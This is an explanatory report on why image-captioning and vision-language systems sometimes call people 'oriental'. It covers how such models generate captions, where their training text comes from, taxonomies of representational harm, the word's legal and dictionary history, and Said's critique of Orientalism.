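# Outdated and offensive racial terms such as "oriental" in machine-written image descriptions

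## How does a machine describe a picture, and where do its words come from?

Image captioning is the automatic production of a caption, a short text describing what a picture shows. It became a research field during the 2010s. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) covers 314 conference papers on English captioning from 2010 to 2024. When a picture shows people, a captioning system sometimes calls them "oriental", a word that English speakers once used freely for people from Asia and now mostly avoid, or uses a racial slur. The system learned these words from human writing, some of which describes pictures and much of which is unrelated to pictures.

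### From photograph to sentence

A computer stores a color photograph, such as one of a woman selling oranges at a street market, as a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The models that Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) built for *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* train on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and cut each one into square patches 14 pixels wide. At that size, the market photograph becomes 16 rows of 16 patches, 256 in all, and each patch is a list of 588 numbers.

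A vision encoder, a neural network for pictures, takes these lists and mixes information between patches, so that the numbers for a patch of sleeve come to reflect the arm inside it and the stall behind it. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) calls the results visual tokens. A small connecting network, the projector, converts them into the format that a language model uses for words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) explains that the language model then handles the converted patches as if they were words in a text, followed by the user's question.

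The language model then writes the caption one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. If v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the caption, the probability of the whole caption is a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the picture and the caption so far. If the caption so far is "An", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Elderly" may get a fairly high probability, "Asian" a lower one, "oriental" a small one, and "carburetor" almost zero. The software picks one token, adds it to the caption and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. If the software always picks the most likely token, "oriental" appears only where it has the highest probability. If it picks at random in proportion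 to the probabilities, a word with a probability of one in a thousand will appear in about one of every thousand picks.

This open vocabulary sets captioning apart from image tagging, where a system attaches labels from a fixed list. A company can delete "oriental" from its list of tags, but it can't read every sentence that a captioning system might write. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) accordingly counts the open vocabulary among the reasons why the harms of captioning are so hard to foresee.

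### Captioning models and vision-language models

The early systems were captioning models, which learned only to write captions. A classic example is the model in *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014). An image network condensed the picture into a single list of numbers, and a second network took in that list once and then wrote the caption word by word. The second network learned its English from captions alone, and it could use only words that annotators had used at least five times in the training captions. About 80% of the model's top-ranked captions appeared word for word in the training set.

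Most systems now in use are vision-language models, which are language models that also take pictures as input and can answer questions about them. Some developers train the vision encoder separately, some train it together with the language model, and a few leave it out and feed in the patches with almost no processing. All of these systems write word by word and learn from large amounts of ordinary text. Brown and colleagues trained their models on a mixture of 70% plain text and 30% pictures with captions. Developers who start from a finished language model typically use one that has learned from trillions of tokens. In such a system, "oriental" could come from old novels or furniture catalogs as easily as from someone's description of a photograph.

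Lee and colleagues separated seeing from wording about as far as possible. They froze GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision of its own, and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector to connect it to an existing vision encoder. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, the combined system scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them, so it was using what it saw. Because the language model's weights had not changed, every word it could use for a picture was one it had learned from text.

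Lee and colleagues also looked inside the system while it processed a photograph of a dog on grass. By the twelfth of the language model's 78 layers, the patches that showed the dog already corresponded to the word "dog". They concluded that the vision side supplies the concept and the language model puts it into words. A dog is an easier case than a person's ancestry, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, the vision side might supply something like "woman who looks East Asian", and the language model would choose between "Asian" and "oriental".

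### Who uses the descriptions

Papers on captioning mention describing images for blind people and people with low vision far more than any other use, according to Wang and colleagues. On the web, such a description is usually alt text, which is text in the page's code that screen-reading software can read aloud in place of the image. Search engines also use alt text to index pages. Wang and colleagues list virtual assistants and explaining medical images as further applications, and some libraries and archives have tried captioning software on uncataloged photographs. Captions also serve as training data for image generators. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, was trained on web pictures and their alt text, and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) concerns a set of 19 million captions in a fixed format for training image generators.

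These uses put different demands on a caption. Berger and colleagues separate descriptions that replace a picture, as alt text does for a blind reader, from captions that add to a picture the reader can see, as in a newspaper. Most captioning research aims to produce the first kind. A sighted reader who sees the words "an oriental woman" under a photograph can look at the photograph and discount the wording, but a blind reader has only the wording. Developers may not have designed the usual training captions with blind readers in mind, though. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work showing that such captions often fail to meet those readers' stated needs.

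### Where the training captions come from

Human-written training captions come mainly from paid annotators and from the web.

The best-known collection with captions by paid workers is COCO (Common Objects in Context), which researchers at Microsoft and several universities built from pictures on the photo site Flickr. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected five independent captions for each picture. The training portion has 413,915 captions for 82,783 images, and the whole collection has just over a million captions. Workers had seven instructions: describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, don't give people proper names, write at least eight words, don't begin with "There is", don't guess about past or future events, and don't guess what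 a person might say. None of the instructions concerned race, so each worker decided alone whether a woman's apparent ancestry was an important part of the scene and, if so, what to call it.

Web collections use existing online text instead of having workers write captions. Conceptual Captions, which Google researchers released in 2018, takes its captions from alt text on billions of web pages. Google says the training portion has 3,318,333 image-caption pairs and stresses that no human annotators took part. Software cleaned the texts and replaced names with general terms, so that "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" became "actor on the red carpet". The captions vary a good deal in quality. Wang and colleagues found one that reads "make a recipe that will please the whole family with this recipe!"

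LAION-5B is far larger, with 5.85 billion pairs of images and alt text. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, drew the pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and discarded those in which text and picture seemed not to match. About 2.32 billion are in English, roughly 700 times as many as in Conceptual Captions. Alt text can be very different from a sentence written to describe a scene, as in two of the captions they print, "Green Apple Chair" and "sun snow dog". They tagged potentially offensive material but left it in so that each user could decide what to exclude, and they strongly recommended the collection for academic research only. It still spread widely. Subsets of it trained *Stable Diffusion*, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes the LAION family as the most common open data for researchers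 who want to reproduce CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with texts. After the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material, a cleaned release followed, Re-LAION-5B, which holds about 5.5 billion pairs.

Newer models also learn from machine-written captions. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of vision-language models from China, describes using an earlier model to rewrite the text that accompanied web pictures. That model was given both the picture and the original text, so a dated word in the alt text could have carried over into the new caption.

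### Four kinds of wording

Research on offensive captions often runs together things that need separate counts. The captions below could all belong to the market photograph.

| Kind of wording | Example caption | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Racial descriptor | "An Asian woman selling oranges" | A word that assigns a person to a racial or ethnic group, whether or not it offends |
| Outdated racial term | "An oriental woman selling oranges" | A racial descriptor that was once in ordinary use and that most writers now avoid |
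| Slur | "A ___ selling oranges", with an insulting word for East Asian people in the gap | A word whose ordinary use is to insult members of a group |
| Stereotype | "An obedient woman selling oranges" | A trait that people commonly ascribe to the group and that the picture does not show |

"Oriental" is a racial descriptor like "Asian", so a study that counts how often captions mention race will count the two words together. It doesn't fit well among slurs, because many people wrote it without meaning any insult. The sentence in the table is even rather friendly, and software that looks for hostility may find nothing wrong with it. The stereotyped caption contains no racial word, and "obedient" is an ordinary adjective, so somebody has to compare the caption with the picture, or compare many captions of women from different groups, to find the fault. Neither a finding that a system writes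 no slurs nor a finding about stereotypes shows how often the system writes "oriental".

### What kind of harm is it?

Representational harm occurs when something portrays a social group as inferior, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Researchers contrast it with allocational harm, in which members of a group unfairly lose out on jobs, loans or housing. A caption seldom affects who gets a loan, but it can affect what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society.

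Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, set out the types for image tagging, and Wang and colleagues had already carried an earlier version over to captions. Captioning research on this pattern works with five:

- Denying self-identification: a system imposes an identity on people without their consent, and perhaps without their knowledge.
- Reifying groups: a system presents the link between certain looks and a social group as a fact of nature, when it is a product of history and culture.
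- Stereotyping: a system repeats oversimplified beliefs that help to keep a group in its place, for instance by adding a gun to the caption of a Black man who holds none.
- Erasing: a system fails to recognize people, or things that belong to a group's identity, such as a menorah.
- Demeaning: a system casts a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect.

Katzman and colleagues set the denial of self-identification apart from the other four types of harm because it wrongs a particular person, while the others concern the standing of a whole group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a broader taxonomy, treats alienation as a separate type, as when a system fails to recognize the injustices a group has suffered, whereas Katzman and colleagues treat that as a form of erasure.

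"An oriental woman" could fall under any of the five harms, though some fit better than others. The system infers the woman's ancestry from her face, which denies her the chance to identify herself. It also treats a racial group as something a camera can detect, which reifies the group. Both objections apply equally to "an Asian woman", so neither explains why "oriental" is worse. Erasure comes somewhat closer, since a woman who thinks of herself as Vietnamese is placed in a very large category, but much the same is true of "Asian". The phrase stereotypes her if readers still connect "oriental" with a stock picture of the exotic East.

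That leaves demeaning as the main candidate for a difference between the two words, but the taxonomy alone doesn't settle the matter. The clearest case Katzman and colleagues give is the racial epithet, whose purpose is to belittle, whereas "oriental" was long used as a neutral word. But they also allow for labels that are generally harmless but demeaning when a system applies them to a particular group, such as "costume" for a religious group's wedding clothes. "Oriental" looks more like one of these labels, since few people mind it when it describes a rug but many do when it describes a person. Whether it demeans the person depends on what the word has meant and who has objected to it, and captioning data can't show either.

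## Why is "oriental" now avoided as a word for people?

"Oriental" originally referred to a direction. It comes from the Latin *orientalis*, "eastern", which comes from *oriri*, "to rise", according to Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *oriental*. English writers first used it to describe the sky in the late 14th century, according to Dictionary.com's *oriental*, and Wiktionary's *Oriental* dates its use for people to the 15th century. For a long time, dictionaries attached no warning to that use. The 1913 entry *Oriental* in Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary defines the noun as a native or inhabitant of the Orient and gives "an Asiatic" as a synonym.

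In the late 19th century, department stores such as Liberty in England and A. A. Vantine & Company in New York also sold furniture and other goods to Western shoppers as "Oriental." Vantine's began with Japanese and Chinese products and later stocked goods from across Asia and the Middle East. A digital project from Bryn Mawr College (2023) argues that such shops let customers own desirable things from cultures they considered inferior without dealing with the people. Universities used the word just as broadly. Merrill Perlman, a former New York Times editor, recalls in Columbia Journalism Review's *How common descriptors fall out of favor* (2014) that departments of "Oriental" studies covered countries as different as China and India.

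American lawmakers still thought the word respectable in the 1970s and used it in laws meant to help the people it described. A federal public works law of 1976 listed "Orientals" among the minorities whose businesses it was intended to support, and a Washington State law of the same period required city contractors to seek out "Orientals" and other minorities as workers and subcontractors.

Some of those people had already chosen another name. In 1968 Yuji Ichioka, Emma Gee and other students at Berkeley founded the Asian American Political Alliance, and historians usually credit Ichioka and Gee with coining "Asian American". Students of Chinese, Japanese and Filipino descent came together under that name in one political movement, and it included a nationality, "American", that "Oriental" left out. Objections to "Oriental" became prominent in the 1970s and 1980s as "Asian" became more common,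 according to the radio program A Way with Words. Dictionary editors were slower to note the change. Perlman found no warning in the 1996 edition of Webster's New World College Dictionary, but by 2004 its editors had added that the word, applied to persons, was "now often regarded as a term of disparagement".

### The laws that removed it

Washington State legislated in 2002, seven years before New York and fourteen before Congress. In *Engrossed Senate Bill 5954* (2002), the Washington State Legislature found the word "outdated and pejorative" when it refers to persons of Asian descent. All state and local statutes, codes and other official documents enacted after July 1, 2002 must use "Asian" instead, and the act adds: "The use of the term 'Oriental' is prohibited." It only urges revision of older documents. The House passed the bill by 86 votes to 6 and the Senate by 42 to 2. Supporters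 testified that the word describes people "from a western perspective", and the legislature's bill report lists no testimony against the bill. In the old contracting law, the same act changed "Orientals" to "Asians" and "Spanish Americans" to "Hispanics" but left "Eskimos" in the same list unchanged.

New York's law is narrower, covering forms and preprinted documents that state agencies, public authorities and municipalities use. Grace Meng, then a member of the State Assembly, introduced *Assembly Bill A7698* (2009) in April 2009, and Governor David Paterson signed it on September 10. Agencies had until January 1, 2010 to replace "oriental" with "Asian" or with a longer phrase about people who have origins in "the Far East countries, South East Asia, the Indian subcontinent or the Pacific Islands". The longer phrase keeps part of the problem, because "Far East", like "oriental", locates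 people by their distance from Europe. In his signing statement, which WNYC (2010) reprinted, Paterson said that the word "has deep and demeaning historical roots".

Meng later took the cause to Congress. The House passed her bill 376 to 0 on February 29, 2016, as the Congressional Record's *Modernization of Terms Relating to Minorities* (2016) shows. The Senate passed it on May 9, and President Obama signed it on May 20. *Public Law 114-157* (2016) changes the definition of a minority in two statutes. One of them had listed "a Negro, Puerto Rican, American Indian, Eskimo, Oriental, or Aleut". The new list begins with "Asian American, Native Hawaiian, a Pacific Islander, African American". Meng told the House that these were the last two places where federal law used "Oriental" for a person.

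The act rewrites two definitions and doesn't ban the word, though commentators often describe it as a ban. The Women's Media Center, for instance, writes in a style guide that the Obama administration barred the word from all federal documents. The act also didn't remove every old racial term from federal law. Barrett (2016), in *Last (?) dated/archaic ethnic terminology stricken from US federal laws*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, pointed to a report that "colored" remained in one section. Local offices didn't have to change their wording, and the Miami New Times found that Miami police still offered "Oriental" as an ethnicity on their complaint forms.

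### The case against the word

One complaint is that "oriental" means "eastern", which fits the people of Japan only from a European point of view. Japan is east of France, but from California it lies to the west across the Pacific. A Way with Words gives this as a reason why the word can sound condescending. This is a fair point about the word's origin, but it is a weaker objection than it seems, because "Asia" is also a name that Greeks gave to lands east of them, and few people object to "Asian".

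Critics also object that the word lumps people together. John Carlos Rowe, a professor of English, called it "extremely inaccurate" for people as different as Egyptians, Japanese, Chinese and Indians. Rowe (2016), writing to the Los Angeles Times, traced the objection to Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), a study of how European intellectuals imagined the East. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries includes a similar note that the word suggests all people from East Asia are the same. Here too "Asian" is only a modest improvement, since it covers more than half of humanity. Anyone who takes the objection seriously has reason to prefer "Vietnamese" or "Korean" where the nationality is known, as several style guides recommend.

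The word's history separates it from "Asian" much more clearly. The historian Erika Lee told NBC News that Americans had used "Oriental" to reinforce the idea that Asians were "forever foreign and could never become American", and that such ideas helped to justify immigration exclusion, segregation and violence. Meng made the same connection in the Congressional Record, recalling that Congress had passed the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, which barred Chinese laborers from entering the country, and the Geary Act, which extended it. The columnist Jeff Yang described a milder association, telling NPR that the word brings to mind "the smell of incense and the sound of a gong". The American Heritage Dictionary bases its advice on this kind of association too. According to its entry for *oriental*, the word is rarely meant as a slur, and some people even use it politely, but it is so closely associated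 with old Western images of Asians that writers should routinely avoid it for people.

That partly explains why "an oriental woman" is worse than "an Asian woman", a question the taxonomies of representational harm left open. "Oriental", unlike "Asian", was the ordinary word during decades when American law kept Asians out. But some readers don't associate the word with that history, so the explanation doesn't apply to them.

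### The dissent

The best-known defense of the word comes from Jayne Tsuchiyama, a doctor of acupuncture and Oriental medicine who uses "Oriental" as a self-description. In the Los Angeles Times' *The term 'Oriental' is outdated, but is it racist?* (2016), Tsuchiyama argued that the word refers to a place of origin, which is not an insult, and that although Asian Americans have heard plenty of racial epithets, nobody has had this one "spat at them in anger". Tsuchiyama granted that harmless words can become insults, citing a short form of "Japanese" that Americans used with contempt while the government interned 127,000 Japanese Americans. On this view, "Oriental" never went through a comparable change and only went out of fashion from the 1950s on.

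The cost of changing names was another worry, because "oriental" appeared in those of 17 of the 58 accredited graduate schools in Tsuchiyama's field, 21 of the 33 state associations and 8 of the 24 national ones. Tsuchiyama had also noticed that white colleagues were keener on the change than Asian ones.

NPR's *My 'Oriental' Father* (2016) describes a father from Hong Kong who uses "Oriental" for restaurants, people and ideas, without malice, and shrugs when asked to stop. In *Disembarking the "Oriental Express"*, Mark Gabriana, a student in Maryland, recounts using the word as a self-description until other students, most of them not Asian American or Pacific Islander, called it insensitive. Asian Americans have also objected to the word. Asian American students promoted the alternative, and Asian American legislators sponsored the laws. Meng told the House that she would not want teachers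 to call her children "Orientals".

Tsuchiyama's claim that nobody uses the word in anger is also too strong. Cortney Chaffin, who teaches art history in the United States, reports in Language Log's *Orient(al[ism]) in East Asian languages* having encountered it firsthand as a racial slur. Still, Tsuchiyama is probably right that such use is uncommon, and the American Heritage editors, who advise against the word, agree. Most of the dispute is about whether a word can offend when the speaker means well. Tsuchiyama thinks the listener should consider intent, while Lee and Yang think the word's history matters regardless of intent. The community dictionary Self-Defined goes further, labeling "Oriental" a racist term and recommending a content warning before discussing it.

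The example of the father from Hong Kong does little to justify a machine's use of the word. Merriam-Webster's entry for *oriental* labels the adjective usually offensive "when used by non-Asian people" about people of Asian identities, so the offense depends partly on the speaker. A captioning system has no ancestry, so it can't be using the word about itself. It also has no tone of voice or known history of good will that might help a listener work out what was meant.

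In 2021 Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, commissioned research on whether people would accept 186 English words on television and radio. The research combined a survey with 37 online discussion groups and 25 interviews, according to Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*. Researchers sorted each word as mild, moderate or strong. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021) lists "Oriental" as mild, meaning unlikely to concern audiences in most circumstances. Chinese participants in the discussions generally found the word mild or not offensive and saw it as descriptive, but they thought there were better ways to describe someone's ethnicity and acknowledged that some people take offense. Participants generally minded it less for food or artwork than for a person.

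These results support Tsuchiyama more than they support Self-Defined, but they have limits. The participants were British and don't share the American history of exclusion. They were judging words for broadcast, where a drama may need an offensive line, but a photo description seldom does. The scale also had no category for "dated" words, and its mild group included "Oriental" alongside "Jew" and "Nazi", which raise quite different problems. Attitudes may also have changed since. Ofcom repeated the exercise with 4,289 adults for *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), and participants felt that society had become less tolerant of discriminatory language.

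### Where and when the word is still ordinary

"Oriental" remained in use for people longer in Britain than in the United States, perhaps partly because "Asian" was a less obvious replacement there. In Britain "Asian" usually means a person with roots in South Asia, for example India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, as Common Errors in English Usage's *oriental* (2016) notes, whereas North Americans often take it to mean East Asian. A British speaker who replaces "Oriental" with "Asian" may therefore make listeners think of South Asia. A 2012 Collins entry reproduced on Dictionary.com defines the noun with no mention of offense, and Perlman thought in 2014 that British usage had not yet turned against the word. It has since done so. The Oxford editors now label the noun "old-fashioned, offensive", and some British campaigners have adopted "East and Southeast Asian" instead.

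The word is becoming less acceptable even when it describes things rather than people. As of February 2025, Merriam-Webster's entry described use of the adjective for elements of Asian culture, such as music or a garden, as "not usually regarded as offensive". By November 2025 the editors had changed this to "increasingly regarded as offensive", and the label on that sense from "sometimes offensive" to "often offensive". Old usage can also remain in careful reference works. Contributors to ADS-L's *banana (UNCLASSIFIED)* (2019), a discussion among scholars of American English, noticed that the Oxford English Dictionary still used "an oriental person" in one of its own definitions.

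Many other uses of "oriental" don't refer to people. Most sellers still use the term "oriental rug", and the Diversity Style Guide's *Oriental*, which advises journalists, expressly allows the word for rugs, art and medicine. Gardeners grow Oriental lilies, jewelers speak of oriental pearls, and biologists call a region that includes southern Asia the Oriental region. Oriental is also the name of a cat breed and part of the names of the Oriental Orthodox Church and Mandarin Oriental hotels.

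Image descriptions may use "oriental" for a rug, a cat, a hotel or a person, and the grammar doesn't always show which sense the writer meant. "An oriental rug dealer" is probably a dealer in oriental rugs, but a reader who can't see the picture can't be sure. A filter that only searches for the word would treat an Oriental cat, a hotel with "Oriental" in its name and a woman at a market described as "oriental" alike.

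In other languages, "oriental" often simply means "eastern". *Europa oriental* is Eastern Europe in both Spanish and Portuguese, and Pyrénées-Orientales is a part of France at the eastern end of the Pyrenees. Uruguay's official name is República Oriental del Uruguay, because the country lies east of the Uruguay River, and its national anthem opens by calling citizens *orientales*. This matters for image-text corpora because most of LAION-5B is outside its English portion, and "oriental" in a Spanish caption may refer to a coastline.

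Translation can also bring the word back into English. The exhibition notice that troubled Chaffin came from a Korean colleague, who had written of "oriental landscape painting" and "oriental sensitivity". "Oriental" is a common English rendering of the Korean *dongyang*, "the East", and a writer who learned it that way may never have heard the American objections.

### Other words with a past

"Oriental" is one of many racial terms that have lost standing, but they have not all gone the same way.

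| Term for a person | Present standing |
|---|---|
| "Asiatic" | Dated |
| "Oriental" | Dated, and offensive to many, more so in North America |
| "Negro" | Dated in the United States, strongly offensive in Britain |
| "Coloured", "colored" | Dated and offensive in Britain and the United States, an accepted group name in South Africa |
| "Eskimo" | Rejected by many Inuit, still in some use in Alaska |
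| "Savage" | Insulting |

The term closest to "Oriental" is "Asiatic", which Webster's 1913 dictionary used to explain it. Common Errors in English Usage now advises writers to prefer "Asian" to either word.

"Negro" has become much more offensive. Martin Luther King Jr. used it throughout his "I Have a Dream" speech in 1963, when it was the respectful term. Ofcom classed it as strong in its 2021 research, and Black participants rated it strongly offensive. It remains in older names such as the United Negro College Fund without much protest. "Coloured" was rated moderate in the same research, a step above "Oriental". In South Africa, however, Coloured is the name of a recognized population group of mixed ancestry, and many of its members call themselves Coloured. A caption that describes a family in Cape Town as Coloured could therefore be accurate and acceptable, but the same caption would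 offend if the family were in London.

"Eskimo" differs from "oriental" partly in meaning. Inuit organizations in Canada and Greenland reject "Eskimo" as a name that outsiders imposed. But "Inuit" doesn't cover the Yupik peoples of Alaska, and some Alaskans kept "Eskimo" because it included both groups. Washington State's legislators left the term in place in 2002, while Congress replaced it with "Alaska Native" in 2016.

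"Savage" is an insult, even though officials and scholars once used it as plain description. The American Declaration of Independence refers to "merciless Indian Savages". Calling someone a savage ranks them below civilized people, as it did when the word was common in print. The definition of "oriental" includes no such judgment. Both words are still ordinary in captions when they don't describe people, as in "a savage storm" or "an oriental lily".

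## What does Said's critique of Orientalism explain about such words?

Edward Said (1935–2003) was a Palestinian professor of literature at Columbia University who grew up under British rule in Palestine and Egypt. In *Orientalism*, Said (1978) makes an argument about how descriptions of a people gain and keep authority. It is more specific than the idea critics of "oriental" usually take from him, that Europeans imagined a single East and looked down on it. His argument gives a reason to object to a word even when the speaker means well, but he was not writing about East Asians, let alone software.

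### The argument of the book

Said uses "Orientalism" in three senses. The most familiar is an academic field, in which anyone who teaches, researches or writes about the Orient is an Orientalist. The second is a style of thought based on a division between "the Orient" and "the Occident", which he finds in writers as different as Aeschylus, Dante, Victor Hugo and Marx. The third, dating from roughly the late 18th century, is a "corporate institution" for dealing with the Orient, including both the officials who ruled Eastern countries and the scholars who described them. He considers the three interdependent. Someone writing an Arabic grammar, a novel featuring a harem or a colonial decree could take the same division for granted.

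Said connected the three through the notion of a discourse, which he borrowed from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A discourse is a body of statements, together with the institutions that back them, that limits what people can say about a subject and still be taken seriously. By 1850 every major European university taught some branch of Oriental studies, and a scholar who wanted a travel grant or a publisher had to satisfy other scholars in the field. Said doesn't claim that the discourse dictated every sentence, and unlike Foucault, he holds that individual writers influenced it, which is why so much of the book consists of close readings.

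Said's first long example is a speech about the occupation of Egypt that Arthur Balfour, a former British prime minister, gave to the House of Commons on June 13, 1910. Another member, J. M. Robertson, had asked what right Balfour had to airs of superiority over "people whom you choose to call Oriental". Balfour denied any such attitude and praised Egyptian civilization as far older than Britain's. He then told the House that Orientals had never in their history shown a trace of self-government. The speech contains no ordinary insults, but Balfour needed the category because a claim about "Orientals" could cover Egypt without any evidence about the Egyptians of 1910.

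The category lasted partly because writers copied one another, and Said describes Orientalism as a system in which each author relies on earlier ones. When the French writer Gérard de Nerval needed village scenes for Syria, he copied passages word for word from *Manners and Customs of the Modern Egyptians* by Edward William Lane, the standard authority on Egypt. By Said's account, Nerval and Gustave Flaubert preferred Lane's descriptions to what they saw on their own travels in the region. Said illustrates the process with a reader who learns from a book that lions are fierce, then meets a fierce lion, and so trusts the author and wants to read more. Other writers respond with books on the fierceness of lions and its origins. Each success makes the next book easier to believe, and the subject narrows from lions to their fierceness.

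The people in these books had almost no part in writing them. One of Said's epigraphs is Marx's line about French peasants: "They cannot represent themselves; they must be represented." His main example is Kuchuk Hanem, an Egyptian courtesan whom Flaubert met on his travels. Flaubert, a wealthy foreign man, told his readers how she was "typically Oriental", and she never speaks about herself. Said also cites an estimate that around 60,000 books about the Near East were written between 1800 and 1950, with nothing close to that number written about the West by people from the Near East.

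### From the argument to the word

Said was not campaigning against a word. He writes "Orientals" freely in his own prose, and what he hoped to get rid of was the whole division between "Orient" and "Occident". A reason to avoid "oriental" has to come from putting several of his claims together:

1. By the late 19th century, a writer who used "Oriental" could count on readers to supply a set of beliefs, for instance that people of the East were sensual, backward, inaccurate and inclined to despotism.
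2. The set included a ranking. To call something Oriental, Said writes, "involved an already pronounced evaluative judgment".
3. The people whom it ranked could do little to correct it, because outsiders wrote the books and often governed the country as well.
4. Readers supply the beliefs whatever the writer intended. A polite speaker who has never heard of Flaubert can still lead a listener to think of someone as exotic or backward.

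If all four hold, good intentions don't make the word harmless. Jayne Tsuchiyama defended "Oriental" as a word that nobody uses in anger. This argument answers her more directly than an appeal to the exclusion laws does, because it doesn't depend on the listener knowing any history.

The fourth step is the weak one, because Said's evidence comes mostly from books of the 19th and early 20th centuries, which can't show what a reader today thinks of. His distinction between manifest Orientalism, the views that people state, and latent Orientalism, an "almost unconscious" layer of assumptions that hardly changes, partly answers this objection. But an assumption that nobody states is hard to detect, and a determined critic can find one anywhere. Researchers could get better evidence by giving two groups of readers the same description of a woman, with "oriental" in one version and "Asian" in the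 other, and asking what they picture. If the answers didn't differ, this argument would fail for those readers, though many people would still dislike the word.

### What replacing the word leaves in place

Suppose a system captions the photograph of the orange seller "A mysterious oriental beauty in a bazaar unchanged for centuries". A developer who replaces "oriental" with "Asian" removes only the word that people complain about. The caption still calls the woman mysterious, treats her as a type, and describes the market as unchanging. Said objected to these features. He writes that descriptions of the Orient were flat declarations in the "timeless eternal" tense, and that they always had a European counterpart, stated or not, that appeared superior.

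The caption "An oriental woman scanning a barcode" contains the dated word but almost none of the portrayal Said criticized. Software that counts outdated terms would flag this caption and pass the corrected version of the first one. Anyone who accepts Said's argument therefore has to measure the word and the portrayal separately, because an improvement in one is not evidence of an improvement in the other.

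Some of Said's tests need adapting for captions. Tense is a poor guide to whether a caption is timeless in his sense, because nearly all captions are in the present tense, and "A woman sells oranges" merely reports what is in the picture. A caption becomes timeless when it treats one woman as an example of what such women always are. Description by outsiders is also a poor guide, because people in photographs rarely write the captions, whether they live in Hanoi or Houston. The woman in Hanoi could still be worse off because English-speaking outsiders wrote a larger share of the text about her city. The imbalance is greatest where outsiders also had power over the people in the picture, as in photographs of the human zoos that exhibited colonized people to paying crowds.

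### Does the argument fit East Asians?

Said confined his study to British, French and American dealings with "the Arabs and Islam". He left out India, China and Japan because he thought Europe's experience of the Near East could be discussed separately. He notes on his first page that Americans are much more likely to associate the Orient with China and Japan. The American dispute over "oriental" is mostly about people of East Asian descent, so his study does not cover the case most relevant to this report.

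Historians of Asian America have filled in much of what is missing from Said's account. John Kuo Wei Tchen's *New York before Chinatown* (1999) traces American images of China from 1776 to 1882. Wealthy Americans of the early republic prized Chinese porcelain and tea as signs of refinement. Showmen later put Chinese people on display, and politicians eventually campaigned to keep Chinese workers out. The United States ruled no part of China then, so it had no equivalent of the colonial administrators prominent in Said's account. Trade, entertainment and immigration politics were enough to produce similar images.

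Robert G. Lee, in *Orientals* (1999), describes six recurring figures in American popular culture, including the coolie, the yellow peril and the model minority. He distinguishes the foreign, which is far away, from the alien, which is nearby but doesn't belong. Most of the people in Said's sources were foreign in this sense. The American "Oriental" was more often a laundryman or a schoolchild in the same town, and the damaging belief was that such a person could never become a fellow American.

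The claim that Orientals don't describe themselves also fits the United States less well. Henry Yu's *Thinking Orientals* (2001) is about sociologists at the University of Chicago who, from the 1920s, studied what they called the "Oriental problem". They recruited Chinese American and Japanese American students, who then wrote about their own communities, though largely with ideas learned from white teachers.

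Said's emphasis on power applies fairly well to East Asia. *Imagining the Far East* (Lan, An and colleagues, 2025) summarizes historical research showing that Westerners in the early 14th century saw China as a kind of utopia. China's image worsened sharply after 1750, as Western power grew, and later films and comics presented East Asian women as exotic, quiet and controllable. Still, Robert Lee explains better than Said why a Korean American would find "oriental" offensive.

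### The critics

Bernard Lewis, a historian of the Middle East whom Said had criticized, objected in the *New York Review of Books* in 1982 that Said had left out much of the field. The main omission was the Germans, who were among its leaders in the 19th century even though Germany ruled no Arab country. Europeans had also studied Arabic long before they could govern Arabs. If the scholarship flourished without an empire, empire can't fully explain it.

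Said had anticipated part of this. In the book he "freely" reproaches himself for neglecting German scholars, and argues that they worked on texts and languages that Britain and France had gathered from the East and claimed the same authority over the subject. But in "Orientalism Reconsidered" (1985), he listed the complaint about the Germans among those that struck him as "superficial or trivial", and in an afterword of 1995 he called Lewis a politically motivated and hostile witness. His original answer is better, but accepting it means conceding that people could write as Orientalists without an empire of their own to serve.

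Critics on the left charged that Said had treated the West as Orientalists treated the East. Sadik al-Azm, a Syrian philosopher, argued in 1981 that a tradition stretching from ancient Greece to the present looks like a permanent European mind, the kind of fixed essence that Said objects to. *Orientalism and ahistoricism* (2021) includes a version of the charge in which Said is an "Orientalist-in-reverse". Al-Azm had used "Orientalism in reverse" mainly for Arab and Islamic writers who kept the division between East and West but ranked the East higher.

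Said answered critics of this kind in the afterword, where he calls the book "explicitly anti-essentialist" and repeats that neither "Orient" nor "Occident" corresponds to any stable reality. He plainly intended the book that way, but he had also written that every European of the 19th century, in what he could say about the Orient, was "a racist, an imperialist, and almost totally ethnocentric". He softened this only by adding that other advanced societies had rarely offered their members anything better. A reader could understandably conclude from this that Said believed in a single Western mind.

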